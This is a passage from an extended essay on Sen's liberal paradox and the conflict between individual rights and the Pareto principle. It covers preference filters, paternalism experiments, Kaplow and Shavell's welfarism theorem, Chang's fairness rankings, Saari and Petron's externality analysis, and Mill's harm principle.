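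Dworkin's filter resolves the case of the novel. Without external preferences, Prude doesn't want to read the book and Lewd does, so Lewd gets it. Harsanyi's filter may not resolve the case. In Suzumura's telling, Lewd wants to educate Prude by having him read the novel, and Prude is afraid of how Lewd might behave after reading it. If each man sincerely wants to improve the other, neither preference is antisocial, so both rankings count in full and the cycle remains. Removing the paradox would therefore require ignoring well-meant preferences about other people's lives as well as malicious ones.

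### Kindness, distress and the censor

The most obvious problem with Dworkin's filter is that it excludes a mother's wish that her son recover from an illness along with a bigot's wish that he not. Dworkin can reply that the son's own wish to recover already counts, and that his mother can still spend her own money on his treatment. Leaving altruism out also protects people whom few others love. Chang gives the example of a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when other white people do. He means no harm, but if society counts his sympathies, it will favor the people he sympathizes with more. For Sen's paradox, we could use a narrower filter that ignores only preferences about matters in somebody else's personal sphere. The mother's wish would then count when a hospital sets its budget but not when her adult son decides whether to accept treatment.

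The boundary between personal and external preferences is harder to draw. Suppose seeing Ben's yellow walls through his window upsets Anna. She would like to be rid of this distress for her own sake, just as she would a headache. Chang observes that if having an external preference satisfied counts as a good, every external preference is also a personal one, so Dworkin needs a narrower idea of a good, perhaps limited to sensory or physical experiences. On that definition, Anna's distress might count when she sees the walls but not when she merely knows about them. This distinction is strange, since knowing about them might upset her more.

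Bernard Williams suggested that a utilitarian should ignore distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But Anna's distress may not depend on any such view, since she may just hate yellow. Dworkin thought that political processes could never reliably separate personal preferences from external ones. He concluded that society should instead give people rights over the decisions that external preferences are most likely to corrupt. This seems sensible, but it replaces the filter with rights, so anyone who adopts it still needs to say what happens when a right conflicts with a unanimous preference.

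If officials decide which preferences are malicious or unreasonable, they have a power that liberals should worry about. Sen's rule largely avoids this because each person decides which of their own preferences to withdraw. A filter based on subject matter is also fairly safe, since an official who ignores everybody's preferences about Ben's walls doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. Still, somebody has to decide that the walls are Ben's business. Counting every preference isn't neutral either, because it lets a large enough majority decide how Ben lives.

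### Experiments on paternalism

An experiment in *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) provides evidence on how common preferences about other people's choices are. In it, 303 people in Cologne, called Choice Architects, decided which options a later participant could choose from. In one round, the options were 15 euros in six months, 2 euros now and 9 later, or 4 euros now and 2 later. The Choice Architects could remove up to two of the three options, which earned them nothing, or they could send advice instead. The later participants ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing an option couldn't spare them the struggle of resisting it.

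On average, Choice Architects removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, the middle one 12 per cent and the most patient one 5 per cent. Only 38 per cent never removed anything in the main rounds. In the rounds where they had removed something, 65 per cent of their answers described the smaller set as better for the other person, and about a quarter described it as worse. The 86 per cent who had raised another participant's pay when it cost them nothing removed the least patient option no less often. Excluding malicious preferences, as Harsanyi proposed, would therefore leave most of this interference in place.

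Ambuehl and colleagues also found that more patient people imposed more patience on others. Choice Architects did consider the other person's wishes, restricting people less if they said they were happy to be impatient than if they regretted it. But they wrongly assumed that others would choose much as they did themselves. In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) distinguish between these two influences on paternalism, one's own preferences and one's beliefs about other people's preferences.

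This doesn't show that a third of people are like Prude, because the Choice Architects gave up nothing of their own, while Prude would read a book he can't stand in order to control what Lewd reads. A preference for a restriction is also unanimous only if the person restricted shares it, and *Free to choose or free to lose* finds that the targets of paternalism oppose it more than other people do, in Denmark and across nine Western democracies.

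People are also much less willing to take a choice away than to influence it. Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail*, ran two experiments with over 14,000 Americans. Each participant made a decision affecting someone who could take a safe 4 dollars or an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing. This person was about to take the gamble only because of a mistake about the odds. In the first experiment, about 85 per cent of participants were willing to correct the mistake, but only about a third were willing to remove the gamble. The second experiment gave similar results. It also required some participants to choose an option for the other person, and about 70 per cent of them chose the safe one.

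So it seems many people thought the safe option was better for the other person but still wouldn't impose it. Sen's rule similarly depends on somebody who has a preference about another person's choice but doesn't want society to act on it. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34 per cent of participants respect both the other person's preferences and their freedom to choose, while 53 per cent care only about the other person's welfare, as they themselves judge it. Sen's rule needs only one person who doesn't want their preference acted on, but that person must also take this attitude when everybody else agrees on the restriction.

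Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues found the preference for milder intervention globally, not only among Americans, in *Paternalism Across the World*, a survey experiment with about 60,000 people in 58 countries. Attitudes still varied widely between and within countries. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) reports that people who would intervene when deciding alone often avoid proposing it when deciding as part of a group. The members of a group could therefore all privately prefer to interfere without any of them proposing it.

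## The welfarist answer: every other principle violates Pareto

A society that leaves nosy or malicious preferences out of its social ranking has to give some wishes less weight than the people who have them do. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School object to this. They think that only what people want should count, including everything they want for one another. On this welfarist view, a right is never a reason in itself, though it may be a useful rule.

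In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2000) use *fairness* for any consideration that has weight apart from its effect on people's well-being. Examples include the idea that wrongdoers should compensate their victims, and Lewd's right to read a novel, if we respect that right for its own sake. The term does not cover views about how to distribute well-being, so a welfarist can still give extra weight to the worst off. If people have a taste for fairness, satisfying it counts toward their well-being like satisfying any other taste.

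### A rule with no one to speak for it

When a right blocks other people's gains, somebody usually has a reason to insist on it, as the stranger whom the sheriff might hang does. But if everyone, including the holder of the right, would be better off without it, nobody has a reason to insist on it. This is the main objection to Sen, and Kaplow and Shavell also raise it against every notion of fairness.

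Kaplow and Shavell assume that people fully understand how each outcome would affect them, so their argument doesn't apply if Prude is wrong about what reading the book would be like. The argument also covers only cases in which everyone loses, and most disputes about rights aren't like that. A liberal might agree to give way in those few cases and insist on rights in all the others. Kaplow and Shavell have two further arguments meant to rule out this compromise.

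### Drivers who are all alike

The simpler argument is about people in identical situations. Suppose a law has to settle who pays for car accidents, and all drivers face the same costs and are as likely to hit someone as to be hit. Under rule A, careless drivers must compensate their victims, and accidents and lawsuits cost each driver 50 dollars a year on average. Under rule B, they cost 40. If we choose A because it is fairer, every driver is 10 dollars a year worse off. Whenever fairness changes the choice between two rules in such a setting, it makes everybody worse off, because any gain in overall well-being is a gain for each person.

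Kaplow and Shavell think these cases are especially important for anyone who accepts the Golden Rule or Kant's categorical imperative. Both ask us to test a principle impartially, as if we had no advantage over others, because otherwise a powerful person could recommend the principle that might makes right.

Chang doesn't dispute the argument. However, the drivers are alike only until one of them has an accident and breaks a leg, and that driver may well prefer rule A. Many rights also exist to protect people who, like Lewd, differ from their neighbours, and an example in which everyone is the same leaves them out.

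### The theorem and its proof

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved a result that doesn't require people to be alike. Let $W$ assign a number to every complete description of the world, with higher numbers for better states. Suppose there is some good that everyone wants more of, and that $W$ is *continuous* in it, meaning that a small enough change in how much of it people have changes $W$ only slightly. If $W$ depends on anything other than people's utilities, then it ranks some state above another even though everyone strictly prefers the second.

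1. Since $W$ doesn't depend on utilities alone, there are two states $a$ and $b$ that give each person the same utility but have different rankings. Say that $W(a) > W(b)$.
2. Let $b_\varepsilon$ be the same as $b$, except that each person has an extra amount $\varepsilon$ of the good. Then $u_i(b_\varepsilon) > u_i(b) = u_i(a)$ for every person $i$, so everyone prefers $b_\varepsilon$ to $a$.
3. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero, $W(b_\varepsilon)$ approaches $W(b)$. So if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, $W(b_\varepsilon)$ is still below $W(a)$.
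4. $W$ therefore ranks $a$ above $b_\varepsilon$, which violates the Pareto principle.

Kaplow and Shavell illustrate this with three legal regimes. In *Fair*, a careless driver compensates the person he hit. In *Unfair*, he pays a fine to the state instead, and public insurance covers the victim, so neither of them is better or worse off than before. *Unfair-II* is the same as Unfair, but costs slightly less to run, and everyone gets an equal share of the savings. With some invented utilities, and a bonus of 5 when wrongdoers compensate their victims, we get:

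| | Driver | Victim | Bonus | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 40 | 50 | 5 | 95 |
| Unfair | 40 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| Unfair-II | 41 | 51 | 0 | 92 |

Both people are better off in Unfair-II than in Fair, but $W$ ranks Fair higher. With a smaller bonus, $W$ would still violate Pareto. If the bonus were only 0.05, a gain of one unit each would outweigh it, but a gain of 0.01 each would not.

Goal rights have the same form as this bonus. The theorem shows that any continuous principle that depends on anything besides utility leads to a conflict like the one in Sen's comparison of a tax with torture, no matter how mild the example is.

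### How this differs from Sen's theorem

| | Sen | Kaplow and Shavell |
|---|---|---|
| What conflicts with the Pareto principle | two people's rights over particular pairs of states | any weight on something other than utility |
| Preferences | the rule must work for every profile | one profile is enough |
| Social ranking | must leave a best state | gives each state a number and is continuous in some good |
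| People needed | at least two | one |

Neither theorem implies the other. Sen's theorem doesn't assume continuity, and his proof works with only three states, but it requires people with rather nosy preferences. The other theorem holds even if the driver and the victim each care only about their own situation.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle must have exceptions. Kaplow and Shavell allow no exceptions, and they reject more than the rights that conflict with the principle. They say that anyone who accepts the principle can't consistently give fairness any weight, even in choices where some people gain and others lose.

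The proof doesn't favour either conclusion. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Taggart (2016) argues that the proof provides no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics. This seems right in Sen's case, since he had already rejected the Pareto principle as a universal rule and can accept the theorem as further evidence against it. The theorem is a problem mainly for people who want to keep both the Pareto principle and some notion of fairness.

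### One society or every society

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on the theorem, accept the proof but deny that it establishes welfarism. The proof concerns a single profile, with everyone's utilities fixed. Welfarism, as social choice theorists use the term, also requires society to combine utilities in the same way whatever people's preferences are.

Suppose a society adds up utilities if nobody is malicious, but ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person if somebody is. State $x$ gives two people utilities of 2 and 9, and state $y$ gives them 5 each. Without malice, society ranks $x$ higher, because its total is 11 and $y$'s is 10. With malice, it ranks $y$ higher, because the lowest utility is 5 in $y$ and 2 in $x$. Either way it satisfies the Pareto principle, since a change that benefits everyone raises both the total and the lowest utility. For any given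 profile, society ranks states by utilities alone, but its choice of method depends on people's motives, which a welfarist isn't supposed to take into account. To exclude such a rule, we need further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence, which here means that the ranking of two states depends only on information about those two.

Kaplow and Shavell (2004), replying under the same title again, agree with this but consider it irrelevant. People who want the punishment to fit the crime want that fit to affect what their own society does. They wouldn't be satisfied if every society looked only at utilities, even if different societies combined them differently. Kaplow and Shavell also find the extra assumptions compelling.

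They are right about the principles they set out to criticise. The society in the example doesn't protect Lewd's reading for its own sake in either case, so it wouldn't satisfy most defenders of rights. But Fleurbaey and colleagues are right that someone can accept the Pareto principle without being a welfarist in the full sense. A liberal mainly worried about malice could make some use of that option.

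### Fairness that gives way to unanimity

Chang had already tried to keep both the Pareto principle and fairness within a single society. He starts with any complete ranking $F$ of states by fairness and revises it only where it conflicts with unanimous preferences. When each stage has a single fairest state, society chooses as follows.

1. Find the fairest available state.
2. If no available state is better for everyone, choose it.
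3. Otherwise, keep only the states that everyone prefers to it, and return to step 1.

Repeating a similar procedure for the remaining states gives a complete ranking, which Chang calls $F^*$. A second version, $F^{**}$, also works for infinitely many states.

In the novel example, if $F$ counts only what each man wants for his own reading, the fairest state is "Lewd reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads", so society chooses it. They would reach the same outcome if their rights were alienable.

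Fairness still makes a difference when people's interests conflict. Suppose Prude and Lewd also have to divide some money, each would benefit equally from it, and Lewd enjoys seeing Prude poor. A utilitarian who counts Lewd's malice may have to give him most of the money. For Chang, the fairest state is an equal division with Lewd reading the book. Society moves from there to an equal division with Prude reading, which both men prefer, and goes no further. Lewd's malice gets him no extra money, because Prude can insist on a fair share.

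Chang avoids the theorem by giving up continuity. In the three-regime example, $F^*$ ranks Fair above Unfair. But if everyone has a penny more in Unfair-II than in Fair, $F^*$ ranks Unfair-II above Fair, and it would do the same for a billionth of a cent. Kaplow and Shavell object that this gives fairness only infinitesimal weight. They point out that a principle could value fairness at a trillion to one against savings, or the reverse, and still be continuous. They wouldn't take seriously a notion of fairness that only broke exact ties.

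Chang replies that a jump is normal when one principle has absolute priority over another. A welfarist might rank states by the worst-off person's utility and use the next person's utility to break ties. If two people have utilities of 1 and 5 in one state, and 1 and 3 in another, the first state is better. But if the second pair rises to 1.01 and 3.01, the second state is better. Continuity therefore rules out some purely welfarist views too.

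Chang also thinks a very small difference in money can matter morally. Suppose a reform benefits everyone, but Anna by only a penny. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that fairness should become relevant if the reform costs her a penny instead. Chang thinks it does because society is then asking Anna to make a sacrifice for other people, and somebody has to justify that to her.

The charge that $F^*$ gives fairness only infinitesimal weight seems exaggerated. Under $F^*$, a tiny gain overrides fairness only if everyone shares in it. If a thousand people would each gain 100 dollars from an unfair rule and one person would lose a penny, $F^*$ can still rank the fair rule higher. Some people will think this gives fairness too much weight.

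Chang also has to give up independence. Suppose the novel exists only in a language that Lewd can't read. Then either Prude reads it or nobody does, and $F^*$ ranks nobody reading it higher. If Lewd finds a dictionary, he could read it too, and $F^*$ now ranks Prude reading it above nobody reading it. Chang accepts this reversal, because Prude has a reason to give up his right only if Lewd might otherwise read the book. Kaplow and Shavell regard independence as part of logical consistency and are surprised that anyone would question it. But Prude's change of mind is sensible, so a rule that follows it isn't obviously confused. Chang cites a result by the economist Kevin Roberts, which implies that any rule that works for every profile, respects unanimity and takes fairness into account must violate either continuity or independence.

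In practice, conflicts with the Pareto principle may be very rare. Since Kaplow and Shavell count tastes for fairness as part of utility, one person who always prefers the fairer state is enough to prevent them, just as one liberal was enough under Sen's rule. Chang expects that such a person will nearly always exist, so $F$ by itself is a reasonable guide to policy. Kaplow and Shavell reply that rarity doesn't matter, because they are asking which criteria we can consistently accept. Chang's functions show that we can consistently accept both fairness and the Pareto principle, but only if we also accept some odd jumps and reversals.

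### Rights as rules for imperfect people

Welfarists don't have to recommend that officials calculate how much happiness each book will produce. R. M. Hare, who defended utilitarianism against the example of the sadist, distinguished two levels of moral thinking. As Taggart explains them, *intuitive* thinking is immediate and often emotional, as when we feel that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others. *Critical* thinking compares the consequences of every available option and picks the best. But people who always try to produce the best consequences may not succeed, so critical thinking can recommend following simple rules instead of calculating.

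Suppose an official decides whether to stop each of 100 people from reading something. Stopping them would raise total welfare by 10 units each in five cases and lower it by 4 units each in the other 95. An official who never made mistakes would raise welfare by 50 units. But one who stopped those five readers and 20 others would add 50 units and lose 80, so a rule that lets everyone read what they like would be better.

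Kaplow and Shavell defend rights against the government in a similar way, as rules for officials whom we can't trust to use their discretion well. They also don't object to ideas of fairness in everyday life. They direct their criticism at legal scholars and policy analysts, who they think should use only critical thinking when they evaluate laws.

Chang objects that this protects people only from officials who make mistakes. Liberals want rights that also hold against an official who correctly calculates that persecuting a hated minority would maximise welfare. A welfarist can answer that we should never trust an official who claims to have found such a case. That may be good advice, but it makes the minority's rights depend on how often officials miscalculate.

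Jonathan Riley, drawing on Mill, uses the Pareto principle mainly to choose a code of rights. Once society has the best code, the principle applies only to choices that people make within its rules. Riley also distinguishes a right from how its holder exercises it. Lewd, for example, has a right to decide what he reads, and he exercises it whether or not he reads the book. The Pareto principle can't override his decision, because society no longer uses it to choose directly between "Prude reads" and "Lewd reads".

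This works only if people would choose a liberal code. If Prude and Lewd considered only this novel, both would prefer a code that gave the book to Prude. They are more likely to agree on a liberal code if they think about all the books they will ever want to read, and all the neighbours who might want to stop them. But even under a liberal code, Lewd may read the novel when both men would rather Prude read it. Anyone who accepts that result agrees with Sen that the Pareto principle shouldn't settle every choice between social states.

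## The view that the theorem matters little

People decide every day what to read and what to wear without causing cycles in social preferences. Saari and Petron (2006), in *Negative Externalities and Sen’s Liberalism Theorem*, treat this as a puzzle and look for something that the usual reading of the theorem overlooks. One can also doubt that rights and unanimity clash often enough to matter, or that political philosophers should care if they do.

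### The missing entries

One of Saari and Petron's profiles, which has four states, fits the story of the novel if we add a fourth outcome in which each man reads half of the single copy.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | each reads half | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | each reads half | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

The rights are the same as before. The next table lists the preferences society uses to rank four of the pairs, with a dash where somebody else's right makes a preference irrelevant.

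| Pair | Prude prefers | Lewd prefers | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads, nobody reads | – | Lewd reads | Lewd reads |
| nobody reads, Prude reads | nobody reads | – | nobody reads |
| Prude reads, each reads half | Prude reads | Prude reads | Prude reads |
| each reads half, Lewd reads | each reads half | each reads half | each reads half |

Society's preferences form a cycle. *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, an earlier paper by Saari, argued that such rules can't distinguish orderly preferences, like the two men's, from cyclic ones, because they don't use the preference behind each dash.

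Saari and Petron use a recipe for constructing examples of the paradox:

1. Pick any cycle of states and give it to everyone as their preferences. Society has to follow it, because everyone agrees.
2. Hand out rights over some of the pairs, so that for each person somebody else decides at least one pair in the cycle. The social ranking stays the same, but society now ignores everyone except the holder of the right on each of these pairs.
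3. Reverse one ignored preference for each person. This turns the cycle $x \succ y \succ z \succ w \succ x$, for example, into the orderly ranking $x \succ y \succ z \succ w$. Society still uses the same information, so its cycle remains.

Every example of Sen's paradox can be constructed this way. In any example, everyone's preference over each protected pair can be changed to match that of the person who decides it. Society's cyclic preferences stay the same, and everyone now shares them. Saari and Petron conclude that minimal liberalism in effect cancels the assumption that people's preferences are transitive.

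This explains very well where the cycles come from, but it gives little reason to stop worrying about them. The missing entry in Prude's column is his opinion on whether Lewd should read. A liberal leaves it out deliberately, because Lewd's right consists in society ignoring that opinion. If society used it, Lewd would no longer be decisive.

### Does every cycle have victims?

Saari and Petron recover some of the lost information by counting how many states a person ranks between two others. Like Blau's test for meddlesome rankings, this count relies on order alone. A decisive person's choice of $x$ over $y$ creates a *strong negative externality* if somebody else prefers $y$ to $x$ and ranks at least one state between them. Lewd's choice to read does this to Prude, who prefers "nobody reads" to "Lewd reads" and ranks two states between them. Lewd has the opposite preference and ranks none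 between them. Prude's refusal to read creates the same externality for Lewd, who prefers "Prude reads" to "nobody reads" and ranks two states between them.

According to Saari and Petron, everyone suffers at least one strong externality in every cycle. They also claim that cycles disappear if a right applies only when its holder's choice imposes no such externality on anyone. They therefore see Sen's cycles as a sign of a dysfunctional society, in which everybody's choices hurt somebody else, and suggest paying more attention to the victims' rights. They compare their restriction to noise laws, which let you play loud music until a neighbour minds enough to complain.

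Piggins and Salerno (2016) corrected these results in *Sen cycles and externalities*. Suppose a third man would most like Prude to read the novel, then nobody, then Lewd. He disagrees with both Prude's choice and Lewd's, but each choice is between two states that are next to each other in his ranking, so he suffers no strong externality. Only people who are decisive over some pair in the cycle are sure to suffer one, and in cycles of four or more states even this holds only if their rankings contain no ties. Piggins and Salerno constructed a cycle with four people, five states and some ties in which nobody suffers a strong externality. Saari and Petron's restriction would leave all four people's rights in force there, so it wouldn't remove the cycle. The corrected theorem is that every decisive person in a cycle suffers at least one strong externality or at least two weak ones.

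There is a bigger problem with treating these externalities as harms. Suppose your neighbour would rather your walls were white than pink. If those are the only options, his objection counts as weak. If you can also paint them cream, which he likes less than white but more than pink, his objection counts as strong and you lose your right to pink walls. Social states are complete descriptions of the world, so some option will nearly always fall in between, such as pink walls and a free lunch for the neighbour. Saari and Petron mention that one could measure the strength of preferences with numbers instead. Adding cream would then make no difference, but Prude could still stop Lewd from reading if he disapproved strongly enough.

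In the novel example, the restriction removes both rights and leaves unanimity as the only constraint. Society may then choose "Prude reads" or "nobody reads", but not "Lewd reads". Saari and Petron note that reversing one of society's rankings is enough to break a cycle, so a milder restriction might save one of the two rights. Either way, the solution gives up minimal liberalism.

Some cycles don't seem to have victims. Piggins and Salerno imagine a university choosing between candidates $x$, $y$ and $z$. Professor A has written papers with $y$ and $z$, and Professor B has written papers with $x$ and $z$, so the university lets each professor settle the order of the two candidates they know best. If A ranks the candidates as Lewd ranks the three original outcomes and B ranks them as Prude does, the university gets the same cycle. But a professor doesn't injure a colleague by thinking poorly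 of the colleague's favourite candidate.

### Coordination and retaliation

Saari and Petron also argue that some limit on rights is almost unavoidable. Suppose one person chooses a number $x$, another chooses $y$, and the consequences are $x^2$ and $y^3$. Each can choose freely until we add a constraint such as

$$x^2 + y^3 \le 1$$

If the first person picks 0.6, the second has to keep $y^3$ at or below 0.64. Sen's ban on cycles is a similar constraint. Each right is harmless by itself, but people sometimes have to coordinate how they use their rights to avoid a cycle.

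Besides signing a contract, people can coordinate by dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose Prude and Lewd each get a copy of a new novel every week. In any single week they face a prisoner's dilemma, but each can play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then doing whatever the other did the week before. If both care enough about the future, Prude will read and Lewd will abstain every week. Saari and Petron argue that such retaliation is always possible, because anyone who imposes a strong externality in a cycle is exposed to one in return. They add that people sometimes lack the power to retaliate. In the 1980s, for example, people who disliked smoke in restaurants could do little about it, and the claims, counterclaims and legislative debates began only once they had gained some power.

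This may partly explain why ordinary life isn't full of cycles. But Prude and Lewd get along only because each gives up his choice of reading for fear of what the other would do. Sen hoped instead that people would come to respect one another's choices. Saari and Petron don't dismiss his theorem, either, and write that it "rightfully remains a source of considerable discussion and insight".

### How often do rights and unanimity clash?

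Brennan (2015), in *Liberty, Preference Satisfaction, and the Case against Categories*, bases a different objection on the philosopher John Broome's distinction between categorical and comparative claims in ethics. Social choice theorists usually set conditions that a rule either meets or fails. Brennan thinks liberty and preference satisfaction are suited to measurement by degree, and he notes that Sen himself speaks of "minimal liberty". If he is right, a sceptic can say that we learn little about how much liberty and preference satisfaction we can have by proving that we can't have both in full.

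In the original example, with one copy and three states, each man has six possible rankings if we leave out ties, so there are 36 profiles. Only two of them produce a cycle, and therefore a clash between rights and the Pareto principle. One is the profile in the story. The other exchanges the two men's roles, so that Prude wants to read and Lewd doesn't, but both would rather Lewd did the reading.

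Each man has one right in each profile, which makes 72 uses of a right. In 18 profiles the two men also agree on which of them should read. Society can handle the two clashes in either of these ways:

| In the two clashes, society | Rights respected | Agreements about who should read respected |
|---|---|---|
| ignores one man's right | 70 of 72 | 18 of 18 |
| ignores the agreement | 72 of 72 | 16 of 18 |

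Both scores are high, and a society that made the first choice would fully satisfy the Pareto principle while respecting 97 per cent of the uses of a right. Brennan compares Sen's problem with Coase's work on social cost. Someone who thinks like Coase would naturally ask how much each side should give up when its loss is weighed against the other's.

The low number of clashes depends partly on how few rights the two men have. Suppose each has his own copy and a right over every pair of states that differ only in his own reading. There are then 576 profiles without ties. In 72 of them, the rights alone form Gibbard's cycle. In another 28, the rights rule out all but one state, and both men prefer another state to it. So in 100 profiles, or about 17 per cent, there is no state that society can choose.

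These counts also treat every profile as equally likely, which is not true of any real society. Clashes never occur if people care only about their own reading, but they might occur every week in a village full of Prudes and Lewds. Rights also matter most when people object to what others do. In the example with a single copy, each man disagrees with the other's choice about his own reading in ten profiles. Both clashes are among those ten, so the rate there is 20 per cent, compared with 6 per cent across all profiles.

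Even if clashes are rare, the theorem would still matter to anyone who believes that society should *always* follow unanimous preferences, or *always* respect certain rights, because one possible exception refutes a claim about all cases. Someone who is content with 70 out of 72 rights has already accepted that rights have exceptions, and someone content with 16 out of 18 agreements has accepted the same about the Pareto principle. Sen concluded that the principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, not that it usually fails.

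Measuring by degrees doesn't settle which exception to make, either. To choose between the two rows of the table, we have to know whether ignoring a man's right is worse than ignoring what both men want. Brennan's approach may be a better way to ask this than a list of conditions a rule must meet, but Sen and his critics still disagree about the answer.

### What a political philosopher might learn

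One can accept these replies and still think that the theorem teaches political philosophers very little. It doesn't reveal a contradiction in the views of liberals who never thought that unanimous preferences should settle everything, or who think that rights limit actions and don't rank social states. *On Sen's Liberal Paradox and its Reception within Political Theory* supports this scepticism. It examines Barry's criticisms of Sen, concludes that the objections to Sen's characterisation of liberty are fundamental and that his defence is unconvincing, and expresses wider doubts about whether social choice theory is a useful way to study individual rights.

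The theorem doesn't help us decide hard cases either. If we want to know whether Lewd should get the book, the proof shows that we can't satisfy every condition, but we still have to work out which one we should give up. Philosophers usually do this by thinking about what makes a right important or a preference worth satisfying, and they could have done so without the proof.

A more modest lesson is that nobody can hold both principles without exception. The sceptic can reply that this is mainly a problem for economists, since few philosophers treated the Pareto principle as beyond question. But Kaplow and Shavell accept it without exception, and they use it to argue that legal scholars should give rights no weight of their own. Philosophers who think rights matter in themselves therefore have reason to care whether that argument works. The conflict also affects the republican account of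 freedom, which philosophers developed themselves, and *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* suggests that republicans need to take the challenge seriously.

The sceptics' objection to Sen's definition of a right is stronger than their claim that the theorem matters little, because Nozick's scheme and game forms still let Prude and Lewd end up with one outcome when both would prefer another. A philosopher who accepts that outcome has to explain why everyone's preference for another isn't a good enough reason to bring it about. The university in Piggins and Salerno's example also still faces a cycle, because it did let the two professors determine parts of a ranking.

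## Where the personal sphere ends

Anyone who wants to protect a personal sphere has to say what belongs in it. Sen did this by example, with the choice between sleeping on your back and on your belly, and Nozick needed a list of rights before people could exercise them. The argument that Lewd should have the novel because what he reads is his own business assumes the very point that Prude disputes.

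### Mill's harm principle

The best-known test is the *harm principle*. In *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The adult's own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to force him. The fourth chapter assigns the part of life "in which it is chiefly the individual that is interested" to the individual and the rest to society.

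The word "chiefly" matters because almost everything we do affects someone else. If Lewd stays up all night with his novel, he will be slow at work and irritable at breakfast. Mill accepted this, and asked whether an act breaks a definite duty to somebody or creates a definite risk of damage. He would not punish a man merely for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty. He would blame a spendthrift for failing to pay his creditors, and would blame him just as much if he had put the money into a sound investment.

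Mill didn't think that every harm justifies interference. Someone who wins a job in an open competition leaves the losers worse off, but they have no right to stop him. So to apply the harm principle, we already need to know what duties people have and which of their interests society should protect.

### Offence and disapproval

Prude could claim that Lewd harms him by disgusting him. In his 1980s work on the limits of the criminal law, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harm from offence. Harming someone, in his sense, means wrongfully setting back their interests, for example by breaking their leg. Offending someone means causing them disgust, shame or annoyance, which usually passes once the cause is gone.

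Feinberg thought the law may sometimes prevent serious offence, but only after weighing the offence against the value of the conduct that causes it. Offence counts for more if it is intense and lasting, and for less if people could easily have avoided it or chose to risk it. The conduct counts for more if it matters a great deal to the person doing it or to society, and for less if that person could do it elsewhere or does it out of spite. If Lewd reads the novel aloud on a crowded bus, the other passengers can't get away, and he could easily read it silently.

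If Lewd reads the book at home, Prude is upset only because he knows about it. Feinberg granted that such distress can be deep, but he didn't think Lewd wrongs Prude by causing it, so he didn't think it justified a ban. If Prude disapproves without feeling distress, he has even less of a claim. Mill thought a person's feeling for his own opinion was no more like the feeling of someone offended that he holds it than an owner's wish to keep his purse is like a thief's wish to take it. That seems right about Lewd's reading, but the comparison works only if we already know who has the right to make the choice.

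### Listing the features of a state

Gibbard gave each person a right over any two states that differ only in that person's features. As the piano case showed, people may describe the same states differently, so whoever writes the official list of features decides who holds the right.

Suppose Anna wants to raise the wall between her garden and Ben's by a metre, for privacy, and Ben doesn't want to lose the sun. Everything else stays the same, so there are only two states to compare.

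| What the list records | Whose feature differs | Who has the right |
|---|---|---|
| how private Anna's garden is | Anna's | Anna |
| how much sun Ben's garden gets | Ben's | Ben |
| both of these | Anna's and Ben's | neither |
| the height of the boundary wall | nobody's | neither |

The third row illustrates a problem with trying to settle the matter by making the list more detailed. As a list records more effects, fewer pairs of states differ in only one person's features. If the list includes Prude's state of mind, Lewd can't open his book without changing one of Prude's features, so he loses his right to read it.

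Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, separate matters that are indisputably private, such as the colour of a shirt, from matters in which people's actions affect one another. In their version of the story of Angelina, she can stay single or marry either of two men, and each man can propose or not. That makes twelve combinations, but only eight are possible, because she can't marry a man who hasn't proposed. Her right to choose a husband therefore depends on what the men do, unlike her right to choose a shirt.

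Even when every combination of two people's choices is possible, listing the combinations may not tell us who has the right to decide. A smoker can smoke or not, and a non-smoker can consent or not. All four combinations can occur, since he can smoke without her consent. Still, as Gotoh and colleagues point out, it would be strange to conclude that he alone has the right to decide whether he smokes.

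The economist Michael Farrell proposed in 1976 that society should group all the states that differ only in private matters, choose a group, and let individuals determine which state within it comes about. The example of the two copies and the street lamp has eight states. If reading is private, society chooses between two groups of four, and so decides only about the lamp. If nothing is private, each state is its own group and society chooses among all eight. Farrell admitted that the formal method doesn't determine how large the groups should be, which he said "has been, is, and is likely to remain a major political issue".

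### Interests and preferences

Mill's principle protects people's interests, which may differ from what they want. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, turns this difference into a formal comparison with the Pareto principle. Let $v_k$ measure how well a state serves person $k$'s interests. State $x$ is a *liberal successor* of $y$ if there is some group $J$ such that

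$$x \succeq_i y \ \text{ for every } i \in J, \qquad x \succ_j y \ \text{ for some } j \in J, \qquad v_k(x) \ge v_k(y) \ \text{ for every } k \notin J$$

In words, nobody in the group $J$ objects to the change, at least one member wants it, and it doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside the group. A *unanimous successor* is the special case in which $J$ contains everybody. So Mill's principle permits every change that the Pareto principle recommends, and it may permit others. For example, if Lewd's reading doesn't damage Prude's interests, Lewd may read even if Prude objects.

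However, this definition permits a familiar cycle of changes when applied to the single copy of the novel. Lewd may move from "nobody reads" to "Lewd reads", since this hurts only Prude's feelings. The two men may then move to "Prude reads", which both prefer. Prude may then put the book down, which disappoints Lewd but does him no damage. These changes don't contradict each other if they are only permitted, but ranking the three states by Mill's principle would lead to Sen's paradox again.

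Green also finds a case in which the principle permits any change. We can think of it as four people sharing a thermostat. Two like the house warm, although a cooler house would be better for them, and two like it cool, although a warmer one would be better for them. Turning the heating up pleases the first two and serves the interests of the others, while turning it down does the reverse. Every temperature is then a liberal successor of every other, but no change has unanimous support.

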